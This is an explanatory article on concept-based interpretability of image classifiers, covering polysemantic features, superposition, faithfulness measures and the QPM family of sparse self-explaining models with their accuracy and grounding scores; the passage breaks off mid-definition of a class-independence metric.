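# Shared features as concepts in neural networks, and how to test whether they are faithful

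## What shared features are and what it means for a concept to be faithful

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class it can assign, such as "bus" or "Doberman". To produce these scores, it computes thousands of intermediate quantities, and part of interpretability research is trying to find out what they represent. Some of them count as evidence for many classes. For example, a quantity that rises whenever a wheel is in view could raise the scores for bus, tractor and bicycle. Knowing this would help explain the network in general, not just its output for one photo. Researchers therefore try to interpret such shared quantities as concepts, meaning properties that people can recognise, like "wheel" or "red eye". These interpretations can be wrong in several ways, and much of the field's work is finding out when they are.

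### From an image to a class score

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the previous layer. Most work on this subject uses convolutional networks, in which a layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the image that records how strongly one unit (a channel, or loosely a neuron) responds at each spot. Near the end, the network averages each map into a single number, a step called pooling. The list of these averages is the layer's activation vector for that image. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this list has 2,048 entries.

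The last step is plain arithmetic. Every class has its own list of weights, one per entry of the activation vector. The network multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias:

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The sum y is the logit, the raw score for that class. Another function turns all the logits into probabilities. If the entries are 2, 0.5 and 0, the weights are 1, −1 and 3, and the bias is zero, then the logit is 1.5. The third entry has the largest weight but contributes nothing, because whatever it responds to is missing from this picture.

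A feature is one quantity that the network computes from its input and that later layers can use. A feature vector is the direction in the layer's activation space used to read that quantity. To read it, one multiplies the activation vector and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. If the direction has a 1 in position seven and zeros elsewhere, the feature is neuron seven. If it has many non-zero entries, the feature is a combination of neurons. Papers use the term differently. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses "feature vector" for the whole pooled list, while *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) uses it for all the activations at one location of the grid. From here on, "feature vector" always means a direction, and "activation vector" always means the list.

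### Shared features and class detectors

Norrenbrock and colleagues built a classifier, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, in which every class score is the sum of exactly five features, each with a weight of one. In their leading example, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features, and the fifth is a different head feature for each breed. If S is the sum of the four shared features, the Rottweiler logit is S + head(R) and the Doberman logit is S + head(D), so the difference between them is head(R) − head(D). Because S cancels, the shared features cannot help the model tell the two breeds apart, though they can help it distinguish either breed from a pelican. Consistent with this, the model labelled a Doberman as a Rottweiler in a photo where the head was out of view.

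A class detector, by contrast, responds to a single class, such as Rottweilers, and to little else. A network could classify dogs very well with one detector per breed, but an explanation built on such detectors is circular, since "the Rottweiler feature is high" only restates the network's classification. Norrenbrock and colleagues make this objection to earlier models in which most features served one class or very few.

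Sharing removes the circularity, but it doesn't guarantee a common property. One number can count towards two classes because both have a long neck, or because it happens to respond to the neck of one and the tail of the other.

### Why one neuron need not be one concept

A feature that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (2020) by Chris Olah and colleagues, is a neuron that responded equally strongly to parts of cars and to cats' paws. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues looked for more such cases in a late layer of Inception V3, a standard image network. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, grouped them by the similarity of their full activation vectors, and averaged the vectors in each group to get a direction. Neuron 35 yielded one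 direction whose highest-scoring images showed only apples and another whose highest-scoring images showed only sports scenes. Eight people were given small sets of images for concepts found this way, each with one image that didn't belong, and they picked out that image every time.

Most of the neurons the team analysed in that layer were polysemantic to some degree. But the number of concepts counted for a neuron depends partly on the researcher's choices. Neuron 1, which responded to underwater scenes, counted as one concept or two (reefs and scuba divers) depending on how close images had to be to form one group. The top 100 images also leave out how a neuron behaves at moderate activation.

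A network might mix features like this for at least two reasons, which have different consequences. One is that it keeps its features perfectly separate, but along directions other than the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two features, a and b, are stored in two neurons and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees. One neuron then holds (a − b)/√2 and the other (a + b)/√2, so both respond to both features. No information is lost, because adding the two neurons' values and dividing by √2 gives back a exactly.

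The other reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature vectors must overlap. In the smallest example from Shi and colleagues, one neuron stores two on-or-off features as h = a − b. A positive value means a is on, and a negative value means b is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is on in one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on in one input in ten thousand. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately then recovers about 99 percent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder recovers at most 50 percent, however rare the features are.

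Choosing a better direction therefore solves the problem completely in the rotated case, but in superposition a reading along any single direction can pick up interference from other features. Looking at the neurons alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that polysemantic neurons alone do not show that superposition is the cause.

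Features that a network was forced to share can be polysemantic too. Norrenbrock and colleagues found one that separates the bronzed cowbird from the similar shiny cowbird by its red eye. Between these species, a visible red eye raised the feature by almost four times its mean value. As they added classes less like the bronzed cowbird, the link to red eyes weakened, because the feature responded to other things in other birds. They hypothesize that such features have one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. They call the evidence anecdotal, and it comes from a single feature. If they are right, calling the feature "red eye" is correct when comparing these two cowbirds but misleading in general.

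### What it can mean to adjust a feature

Papers speak of adapting, disentangling or discovering features, and these words cover quite different operations.

When a researcher fixes the assignment matrix, the table of which features count for which classes, and then trains the earlier layers further, an axis that used to respond to one thing comes to respond to another. *DINO-QPM* (2026), a follow-up to the model with the two dogs, describes the features as adapting to a forced assignment. What one learns about the retrained network may therefore be false of the original.

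Rotating the activation vector and the class weights together doesn't change the logits, because the dot products between them stay the same. The axes can therefore be rotated without changing the network's output. Principal component analysis, for example, picks new perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most.

One can also drop the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues argue for this because nothing in a network forces its concepts, such as different parts of one animal, to be perpendicular. They also let a concept be a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single line. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the activations, don't require perpendicular directions either. These choices change only how we describe the network and leave its computation alone, so a description can be poor even when the network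 behaves exactly as before.

### Three claims in one explanation

Anyone who explains a decision by concepts makes three claims: that each feature detects what its name implies, that the network uses the feature for this decision, and that the listed concepts account for the whole output. People often confuse these claims. Suppose a classifier gives a photo a logit of 5 for "fire engine", and a researcher explains the score as 2 from "wheel" plus 3 from "ladder".

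Suppose the "wheel" feature in fact responds to any dark disc, including manhole covers and frying pans. The score still depends on the feature, and 2 plus 3 is still 5, but the name "wheel" is wrong.

Now suppose that the feature does detect wheels, but its weight for fire engine is zero and the two points come from an unlisted headlight feature. In all of the researcher's photos, wheels and headlights appear together and equally strongly. The feature is therefore named correctly, and the listed contributions add up to the correct score on every photo, but the network doesn't use wheels for this decision. If someone painted over the wheels and left the headlights, the score would stay at 5.

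In the last variant the names are right and the network uses both features, but they contribute only 5 points to a logit of 9. The other 4 come from a feature for large garage doors, which is missing from the list. A reader would conclude that the network recognises the vehicle, when almost half of the logit comes from the building behind it.

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than chance. The highest is that an account in terms of features predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to fit it. In between, they separate a replacement that preserves the network's behaviour from an intervention on the feature that changes behaviour along the claimed route. The headlight case meets the first of these two standards but not the second. They also note that a feature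 that is easy to describe in words may not be one the network uses. A neatly labelled grid of images therefore doesn't show by itself that the network uses the features it illustrates.

### The formal definition of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it plausible. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a formula:

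Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d( φ(X), s(E(X)) ) dX

φ(X) is the network's output for an input X, and E(X) is the explanation, for instance a list of concept scores with their importances. The surrogate function s rebuilds the output from the explanation alone. The function d measures the distance between the real and rebuilt outputs, and the integral adds up that distance over all inputs. Despite the name, lower values are better. At zero, the surrogate reproduces the network's output for every input, and the explanation is completely faithful.

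The choice of s and d matters. If the explanation is the picture itself and the surrogate is the network, the distance is zero, but nobody has learned anything. Kumar and Ahuja therefore want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, since it represents the calculation a reader would do mentally to get from the concepts to the prediction. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances, because an error in an unused part would go unnoticed. And d should cover all the classes. If the network gives fire engine, bus and cat the logits 5, 4 and 0, and the surrogate gives them 5, 0 and 4, the top class and its logit are correct but the other two logits are wrong.

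The formula mainly tests whether the list accounts for the output. It doesn't test the names, since relabeling "wheel" as "banana" leaves the distance unchanged. How well it tests use depends on which inputs are included. Nobody can integrate over every possible image, so in practice researchers average over a test set. On the fire-engine photos, the mistaken wheel explanation would have a distance of zero. Over all possible images the distance would be greater than zero, because some of them show wheels without headlights.

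### Self-explaining networks

When a model has its explanation built in, the sum in the explanation is the sum that the model computes. Kumar and Ahuja remark that such a model needs no faithfulness check, and they are right about the arithmetic, but this doesn't establish what the terms of the sum mean. The meaning of the terms was already a difficulty in an influential early design by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

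They started from linear regression, which people can read because the inputs mean something, each coefficient gives a signed contribution, and the contributions simply add up. They then replaced the raw inputs with learned concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) and let the coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Without further restriction, this explains nothing, because a large enough network inside θ could do all the computation. So training included a penalty to make the coefficients behave, near each input, like the fixed coefficients of a linear model.

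Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required concepts to have fidelity, diversity and grounding. Fidelity means that the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input, and they enforced it by training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the concept scores. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to describe an input, and they used a sparsity penalty to encourage this. Grounding means that a person can understand each concept immediately. They had no training term for grounding and only displayed the examples on which each concept scored highest, acknowledging that this requirement was more subjective. They tested faithfulness, which is separate from fidelity, by setting a concept's coefficient to zero and checking whether the drop in the predicted class's probability agreed with the relevance the model had assigned to that concept.

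The trials were small. They used handwritten digits, several tables of data, and low-resolution colour images, and the model reached 78.6 percent accuracy on the images. There was little evidence of grounding beyond one concept in the digit trial that seemed to represent the diagonal strokes typical of a 7. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the design pioneering, but caution that giving contributions a separate slot doesn't make them meaningful, since their values may still encode spurious correlations. Seven years after the original paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues kept diversity as a goal but chose not to measure the grounding of individual features, because polysemantic features were likely to occur in their model and hard to measure.

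## Fine-tuning features so that several classes share each one

A classifier with 50 features and 200 classes cannot have a separate detector for every class. Thomas Norrenbrock and co-authors at Leibniz University Hannover have built a series of image classifiers based on this fact. They train an ordinary network, keep a few of its features, fix which features count for which classes, and then retrain the earlier layers so that each feature adjusts to the classes that share it. The finished models are self-explaining networks in the sense of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, except that the coefficients are the same for every image. They also work at a much larger scale, up to ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 classes. Most of the detailed experiments use CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species with about 6,000 training photos. The photos have human labels for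 312 visible attributes, such as wing colour, but none of these models uses them in training.

### The SLDD-Model

Norrenbrock, Marco Rudolph and Bodo Rosenhahn introduced the method in *Take 5* (2023) as the SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision". They started from a dense network, in which every feature has a weight for every class. With ResNet-50's 2,048 features and 200 bird species, that is 409,600 weights, too many for a person to read. They aimed for an average of five features per class, from a pool of 50. The figure five comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, give or take two.

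They selected existing features rather than computing new mixtures of them, because selection takes less computation and keeps whatever meaning a feature already had. To set the last layer's weights, they used glm-saga, an algorithm that fits sparse linear classifiers. It returns a series of solutions with different numbers of non-zero weights, and they took one that averaged five per class. Then they froze that layer and trained the rest of the network further.

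When a class depends on only five features, it is wasteful if several of them respond to the same thing. The team therefore added a diversity loss to the training:

L_div = − Σ (over grid positions) max (over features) ŝ

ŝ is a feature's map, normalised to add up to one and then scaled by how active the feature is and how much it counts for the predicted class. At each position, only the largest ŝ enters the sum, so two equally important features that peak at different spots make the sum twice as large as if they peaked at the same spot. Training maximises the sum, which spreads the features over the image. This separates features in space, but not necessarily in meaning. For example, a colour feature and a pattern feature for the same wing would overlap completely despite being different concepts.

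A later comparison by Norrenbrock and colleagues indicates how much the retraining matters. Fitting a sparse last layer with five features per class to the unchanged features of a dense ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 78.0 percent on CUB and from 76.1 to 58.0 percent on ImageNet. The SLDD-Model reached 84.5 and 72.7 percent with 50 features in total, while the sparse layer without retraining used 809 for CUB and 1,627 for ImageNet. The retrained features must therefore differ considerably from the original ones.

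However, the SLDD-Model's weights are arbitrary real numbers, which makes classes hard to compare. On ImageNet, the same team found 14 pairs of classes whose weights were more than 99 percent similar. The model repeatedly represented a class by one positive weight and one extremely negative weight. A reader then has to compare the sizes of the weights, so a short list of features explains little.

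### Q-SENN

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) makes each feature's relation to a class positive, negative or neutral. It starts from the least sparse solution that glm-saga returns, keeps the weights with the largest absolute values, an average of five per class, and sets the rest to zero. Each kept weight becomes +α or −α, depending on its sign, where α is the average absolute value of the kept weights. For example, if the weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.05 and three are kept, α is 0.7 and the new weights are 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. Since α is the same for all features and classes, one can read the weights as +1, −1 and 0.

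Equal weights make it harder for a feature to become a class detector. If a feature had weight 2 for one species and 0.1 for another, increasing it would mostly favour the first species, and training could turn it into a detector for that species. With equal weights, increasing the feature raises both logits by the same amount, so some other feature has to separate the two. The features also became more like switches, as the activations of 80 percent of them on CUB fell into exactly two groups, compared with 53 percent with unrounded weights.

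Q-SENN also repeats the assignment. After the features have adapted to one table, the team computes a new table for the adapted features and retrains, for four rounds in total. The team argues that a feature becomes more general when many classes share it, so a link based on a coincidence in the training photos stops being useful and drops out in the next round. The ablations, in which the team removed one component at a time, partly support this. Accuracy on ordinary CUB photos was 85.9 percent with or without repetition, but repetition helped when the test photos had different backgrounds.

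That 85.9 percent comes from larger images than later papers used. On the smaller images now standard for comparison, Q-SENN reached 84.7 percent on CUB and 74.3 percent on ImageNet. The model was still hard to interpret in some ways. Classes averaged five features, but some had many more than others, and each class still had its own bias. The negative weights also mean that the model can give a class a higher score because something is missing from the photo.

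### QPM: one optimisation for the whole table

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, which the comparison of Rottweiler and Doberman introduced above, removes the biases and the negative weights and gives every class exactly five features. Its main technical change is in how it finds the assignment matrix. Glm-saga improves the weights in small local steps, and its users then pick or round a solution. Norrenbrock and colleagues instead wrote the selection of features and their assignment to classes as a single problem with yes-or-no variables. The variable s_d is 1 if the model keeps feature d, and w_cd is 1 if feature d counts for class c. They look for the values that maximise

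Z = Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

The first sum runs over all classes and features, the second over all pairs of different features, and the third over all features. The problem is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns by each other.

The number a_cd measures how useful feature d is for class c. It is the Pearson correlation, over all training images, between the feature's activation and a label that is 1 for images of class c and 0 for the rest. A feature that is usually high for cardinals and low for other classes has a high value for "cardinal". Using a measure of how well a feature ranks images of the class above the others instead gave slightly lower accuracy (84.8 against 85.1 percent on CUB). Correlation suits this model because the finished model adds up its features.

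The penalty r_de is high when features d and e are redundant. It is the cosine similarity between their columns in A, with negative values set to zero, so it depends on which classes the features go with, not on what they respond to in the image. A beak feature and a tail feature that are high for the same species would count as redundant. This is reasonable for classification, because both features would help separate the same classes, but it could discard a concept that people would find informative.

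The bias b_d favours features that respond to a small region. For each training image, the feature's map is normalised to add up to one, so its largest value is close to one when the response sits in a single spot. The bias averages these largest values, giving more weight to images on which the feature is strongly active. Users can replace b with another preference, for example for features that respond near the centre of the image.

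For ResNet-50 on CUB, the solution has to meet these requirements:

- The model keeps 50 of the 2,048 features.
- Every class gets five of the 50.
- No two classes get the same five.

The last requirement matters because two classes with the same five features would always have the same logit. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50, so there are plenty of different combinations to assign to the classes.

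### A small case by hand

Suppose there are three classes and four features. The model may keep three features, and each class gets two of those. R and b are zero, and the correlations in A are as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Class 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the model keeps features 1, 2 and 3, the best pair for class 1 is features 1 and 2, which add up to 1.1. Class 2 gets features 1 and 3, which also add up to 1.1, and class 3 gets features 2 and 3, which add up to 1.0. The three pairs are different, and their sums total 3.2.

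Replacing feature 3 with feature 4 leaves class 1 at 1.1, but class 2 must then use features 1 and 4 (0.8) and class 3 must use features 2 and 4 (0.7), for a total of 2.6. Replacing feature 2 instead also gives 2.6, and replacing feature 1 gives 2.4. The solver therefore keeps features 1 to 3. The redundancy penalty would make feature 4 an even worse choice, because it correlates equally with all three classes and its column has a cosine similarity of about 0.88 with each of the others, compared with about 0.68 among features 1 to 3.

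The logits of the finished model are

y₁ = f₁ + f₂

y₂ = f₁ + f₃

y₃ = f₂ + f₃

With these equations, a feature that detects only one class works poorly. Suppose feature 1 responded only to class 1. On a photo of class 1 with f₁ = 2 and the other features at zero, classes 1 and 2 would both score 2. Training can break this tie by making feature 2 respond to class 1. On a photo of class 2, feature 1 would be zero, and if feature 3 had the value 2, classes 2 and 3 would tie. Training can break that tie by making feature 1 respond to class 2 as well. Each feature ends up high for both of its classes and low for the third.

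On CUB, the 50 features have 1,000 assignments to species, so each feature is used for 20 species on average. On ImageNet, the average is 100 classes. Using few features per class would not be enough to produce this sharing. PIP-Net, an earlier model, used about 12 features per class on CUB but 731 in total, and many of them responded mainly to one species.

Giving every class the same number of features also helps. When the team instead required an average of five features per class, the features of classes with fewer became more class-specific, and accuracy on CUB fell from 85.1 to 84.3 percent. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the difference was not significant.

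Even when several classes share a feature, it may not represent a property they have in common. For the training loss, the ideal feature 1 indicates whether an input belongs to either class 1 or class 2, regardless of how it does so. The main reasons to expect a common property are that each feature already correlated with its classes before it was assigned to them, and that detecting a single property is often the easiest way for a network to respond to several classes.

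### Solving and retraining

The full problem is too large to solve directly, partly because the rule against identical classes applies to 19,900 pairs of classes on CUB and 499,500 on ImageNet. QPM therefore leaves out most of the rules at first. It gives the commercial solver Gurobi only the number of features to keep and the total number of assignments, which is 1,000 on CUB. It then checks the solution and adds rules that each class with too few features must have at least five and that any two identical classes must differ. These rules cover only a set of features that QPM gradually extends. It solves the problem again with the added rules, and repeats the process until no class has too few features and no two classes are identical. Because the total allows an average of five features per class, requiring at least five for every class also prevents any class from having more.

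The team simplifies R as well, setting all similarities below a cut-off to zero. They choose the lowest cut-off that allows a group of 50 features with no penalty between any of them. An approximate search for such a group also gives the solver a starting point.

The search usually takes less than four hours for the birds or cars and about eleven for ImageNet. The time doesn't depend on the number of training images, because A, R and b summarise them, but it rises steeply with the number of features to keep. The team calls the solution optimal, which is true of the relaxed problem. To measure the effect of the relaxation, they spent three days on the full problem for CUB with five random starts. This raised the score Z by 0.5 percent, when the most possible in theory was 3.7 percent, but lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. A, R and b only approximate what makes a good classifier, so a more exact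 solution seems to offer little benefit.

After the search, the team discards the other 1,998 features, freezes the assignment matrix, and trains the earlier layers for another 40 passes over the training images. The loss is the usual classification loss plus the diversity loss.

The results depend on the original network. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained weights for ResNet-50, and the team chose the older set because the newer set's features were already close to class detectors. With the newer weights, a sparse layer with 1.1 features per class reached 66 percent accuracy on ImageNet, while the older weights needed 4.7 features per class to reach 58 percent.

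The extra terms in Z improve accuracy only slightly. QPM reached 84.6 percent on CUB with A alone, 85.0 with A and R, and 85.1 with A, R and b, while results varied by about 0.3 points between random starts. Adding R did make the final features clearly less similar to one another.

QPM cannot count a feature against a class. In the team's example, all the birds in a dataset have black beaks except for one species. One negative weight for "black beak" would describe that species, but QPM might have to assign the feature to all the others. The team found no sign that its datasets needed negative weights.

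### CHiQPM: similar classes that differ in one feature

A QPM explanation is easiest to use when two classes share four of their five features, as Rottweiler and Doberman do. But on CUB, only 0.13 percent of species pairs, or about 26, shared four features. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce more such pairs.

They measure how similar two classes are by taking the dot product of their rows in A. They then require each of the most similar pairs to share exactly four features. The number of required pairs is half the number of classes, or 100 on CUB. After finding a first solution, they keep the 50 selected features but let the solver exchange some of the required pairs for others that fit better, as long as the number of close pairs does not fall. Requiring many more pairs began to lower accuracy, probably because the rule then covered species that don't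 have four properties in common. On ImageNet they left the rule out because the search produced more than enough close pairs without it.

The new rule creates a problem in training. Take a photo of class T, a similar class S that shares two of T's three features, and a third class with entirely different features. For the standard classification loss, the gradient on a class's logit is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. The gradient on a feature is the sum of these values over all the classes that use it. With p_S and p_other as the probabilities of the two wrong classes, this gives

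shared feature: (p_T − 1) + p_S = −p_other

feature that only T has: p_T − 1 = −(p_S + p_other)

Suppose the model gives T a probability of 0.6, S 0.3999 and the third class 0.0001. The size of the gradient is then 0.0001 for each shared feature and 0.4, or 4,000 times as much, for the feature that only T has. The team found roughly this ratio in an example with three classes and seven features, using typical activation levels from CUB. Nearly all the training signal goes to the one feature that separates the similar classes. That feature can reduce the loss by responding to anything typical of T, so a red-eye feature may start to respond to the rest of the bronzed cowbird too. The rule that makes classes easy to compare therefore also pushes the deciding feature towards becoming a class detector.

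To correct this, the team added the Feature Grounding Loss:

L_feat = − (mean activation of the true class's features − mean activation of all other features) / highest activation

This term now pushes all the features of the true class up equally, whether or not a similar class shares them, and pushes all other features down. Dividing by the highest activation prevents the model from lowering the loss just by making every activation larger. A mistake in the code doubled the second mean in all the experiments. The team repeated some experiments with the correct formula and found a negligible difference.

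The loss left accuracy on CUB unchanged at 85.3 percent. It reduced the share of features active on a test photo from 40 to 22 percent, and the features matched the annotated attributes better. An ordinary penalty on large activations achieved less on both measures. The loss may not solve the whole problem, because it favours activity in all of a class's features on every photo of that class, even when the relevant part is out of view. In the team's own example, the red-eye feature hardly responded to a bronzed cowbird whose red eye was pale and barely visible, as it should, but this is only one photo.

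CHiQPM also sets all negative feature values to zero, so a feature that is absent from a photo adds nothing to the logit. In QPM, an absent feature changes the logit by an amount that the explanation doesn't show. This happens because QPM subtracts each feature's average before the retraining, which leaves absent features with negative values that differ from feature to feature. CHiQPM can also return a set of classes that share the strongest features in the photo. The user calibrates the size of this set so that it contains the correct class at a chosen rate.

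### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

The table gives the percentage of test photos that each ResNet-50 model classified correctly. The team cropped the CUB photos to the bird.

| Model | Weights in the last layer | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | Any value, 2,048 features per class | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer, no retraining | Any value, 5 features per class | 78.0 | 58.0 |
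| SLDD-Model | Any value, 5 on average | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | −1, 0 or +1, 5 on average | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 0 or 1, exactly 5 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 0 or 1, exactly 5 | 85.3 | 75.3 |

QPM's accuracy is 1.5 percentage points lower than the dense network's on CUB and 1.9 points lower on ImageNet. For CHiQPM, the drops are 1.3 and 0.8 points. These drops are small given that both methods replace 2,048 weights per class with a list of five features. Allowing ten features per class raises QPM's accuracy to 85.7 percent on CUB and 74.5 percent on ImageNet, but makes the explanations longer.

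The differences between the sparse models are less clear. On CUB, the differences between successive models are about as large as the variation between random starts. QPM led the SLDD-Model by about one point with Inception V3, but was slightly behind it with ResNet-34 and a small Swin Transformer, a newer type of image network. QPM's more certain advantage is that its classes are easier to compare.

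CHiQPM's gain of 1.1 points on ImageNet is larger, but the new rule about similar classes cannot explain it because the team didn't use that rule on ImageNet. The more likely causes are the grounding loss, the removal of negative values, and retraining for 70 passes instead of 40.

The features changed more in this longer retraining. On CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.78 between a feature before and after retraining for CHiQPM, compared with 0.86 for QPM. Squaring these correlations gives the variance shared by the old and new versions, about 61 and 74 percent. An explanation of the finished model is therefore at best a rough guide to the original network.

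### DINO-QPM: a frozen backbone with a trained adapter

All the models so far retrain the whole network, which takes a lot of compute when the network is large. In April 2026, Robert Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn published *DINO-QPM*, which applies the method to DINOv2, a vision foundation model (a large general-purpose network that others build on). DINOv2's developers trained it without labels. *DINO-QPM* leaves DINOv2, the backbone, unchanged and trains only a small network on top of it.

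DINOv2 divides a picture into patches and returns a list of 768 numbers for each, along with one summary list for the whole picture. Most classifiers use the summary, but the team ignores it because its entries can't be traced back to a place in the image. Instead, they pass each patch's list through a four-layer adapter that turns it into 512 new features, and average each feature over all patches. The remaining steps follow QPM. They first train the adapter with an ordinary dense last layer, then let the solver choose 50 of the 512 features and assign five to each class, and finally retrain the adapter with that assignment fixed. During retraining, they also penalize the size of the activations, which suppresses scattered responses in the background.

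DINO-QPM reached 88.3 percent accuracy on CUB photos without cropping and 94.0 percent on Stanford Cars. A linear probe, a dense linear classifier on the summary list, reached 87.9 and 91.7 percent. The ResNet-50 version of QPM reached 82.9 and 92.1 percent under the same conditions. DINO-QPM thus beat a dense classifier on the same backbone, though not the strongest one, since the developers of DINOv2 obtained better results with a probe that used several layers at once. Training takes about 6 seconds per pass, compared with 40 for the ResNet-50 models. Reducing the model to 40 features and four per class left accuracy the same on both datasets.

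On CUB, the sparse model was also ten points more accurate than the dense model from the first stage of its own training, which reached 78.1 percent. At least some of this gain should be credited to the penalties on activations rather than to the shared features, because those penalties were present only in the second stage, and accuracy rose markedly as the team strengthened the penalty on the feature maps. Accuracy also depended heavily on the backbone. It was 83.4 percent with a smaller DINOv2, 86.5 with a larger one, and 37.1 with the original DINO.

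The adapter computes the 50 features from the output of the frozen DINOv2 backbone through four trained layers, so they are features of the adapter, not of DINOv2. Their explanations apply to the combined classifier and don't show which features DINOv2 uses internally.

### What the last layer guarantees

In QPM, CHiQPM and DINO-QPM, the sum of five numbers is faithful by construction, as in any self-explaining network. The assignment matrix also makes some errors predictable. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that their ImageNet model assigned both the Rottweiler's and the Doberman's head feature to the black and tan coonhound. A photo showing little more than a head could therefore lead the model to confuse either breed with the coonhound, and they found photos in which this happened.

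The guarantee doesn't cover what the five features detect. The researchers named the "head" feature after looking at where its map was bright. They describe another of the coonhound's features as a neck, and the model also uses that feature for pandas or bears. It may detect a kind of neck or several unrelated things. In the CHiQPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features are a greater problem on ImageNet, where so many classes share each feature. A feature might also detect a single property that people have no word for, and looking at examples may not be enough to tell these cases apart.

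Even the location of a feature's response can be misleading. One feature of CHiQPM's ImageNet model put a large part of its activation on the same patch of the image, whatever the picture showed. DINO-QPM's maps fit the outlines of the birds much better. For example, the model distinguishes Brewer's blackbird from the similar rusty blackbird by a feature whose map is bright at the beak, where ornithologists also look. But each patch's list of numbers in DINOv2 can include information from the rest of the picture, and the team suspects that the larger DINOv2 did worse because its patches contained too little of this information. So a bright spot on the beak shows where the feature is high, though the information behind it may come from elsewhere in the photo.

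## Measuring whether a shared feature detects a general concept

A heat map shows one feature on one photo, so even a large gallery of heat maps covers only a small part of what a model does. To compare whole models, Norrenbrock and co-authors compute scores over a full set of photos. Five of these scores help assess whether shared features are general concepts. The table shows the results on CUB with ResNet-50. Alignment is a ratio, and the other scores are percentages. Lower is better for dependence, and higher is better for the other four.

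| Model | Dependence | Class-independence | Contrastiveness | Attribute alignment | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 10.4 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 1.0 | 34.0 |
| Sparse layer, no retraining | 49.2 | 97.8 | 74.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| PIP-Net | – | 75.6 | 99.5 | – | 6.7 |
| SLDD-Model | 46.9 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 30.0 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 2.2 | 23.4 |
| QPM | – | 97.0 | 96.0 | 1.9 | 47.9 |
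| CHiQPM | – | 94.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 75.0 |

The dependence scores come from versions of the models trained on larger photos, as do the alignment scores of every model except QPM and CHiQPM, so small differences between columns mean little. The models in the first two rows have the same features and differ only in the last layer, so a score that changes a lot between them mostly measures the last layer.

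### Dependence

When Norrenbrock and colleagues introduced Q-SENN, they measured how far each classification relies on its most important feature. For each photo, they multiply every feature by its weight for the predicted class and drop the signs. Dependence is the largest of these products divided by their sum, averaged over all photos:

γ = average over photos of ( max |wⱼfⱼ| / Σ |wⱼfⱼ| )

If five features contribute 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the dependence for that photo is 2/5, or 0.4. A class detector should supply most of the score for its class, so high dependence suggests class detectors. As a check, the team compared PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights for ImageNet. Dependence was 44 percent for the newer, more class-specific set and 3 percent for the older one.

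That comparison is fair because both networks have a dense last layer with 2,048 features. Comparing a dense layer with a sparse one would be unfair, because a sum of five features can't have a dependence below 20 percent, while a sum of 2,048 can come close to zero. The team warns that dense layers often have low dependence for this reason. On CUB, fitting a sparse layer to the dense network's unchanged features raised dependence from 10.4 to 49.2 percent, although no feature had become more specific to a class. The 10.4 figure is also unreliable, since its standard deviation over five runs was 11.0.

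Dependence can also be misleading among sparse models. If a general "wheel" feature supplies most of the score for "bicycle", dependence is high even though the feature is not a class detector. If a model uses five separate cardinal detectors that contribute equally to the score for "cardinal", dependence is 20 percent, the lowest possible value for five features. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out this second problem in the QPM paper and replace dependence with a measure that uses only the features.

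### Class-independence

The replacement asks how much of a feature's total activation falls on the class that activates it most. For each feature d, they first subtract its lowest value in the training set, so that every activation is zero or more. The share of class c is then

φ_cd = (sum of feature d over the photos of class c) / (sum of feature d over all photos)

and class-independence is

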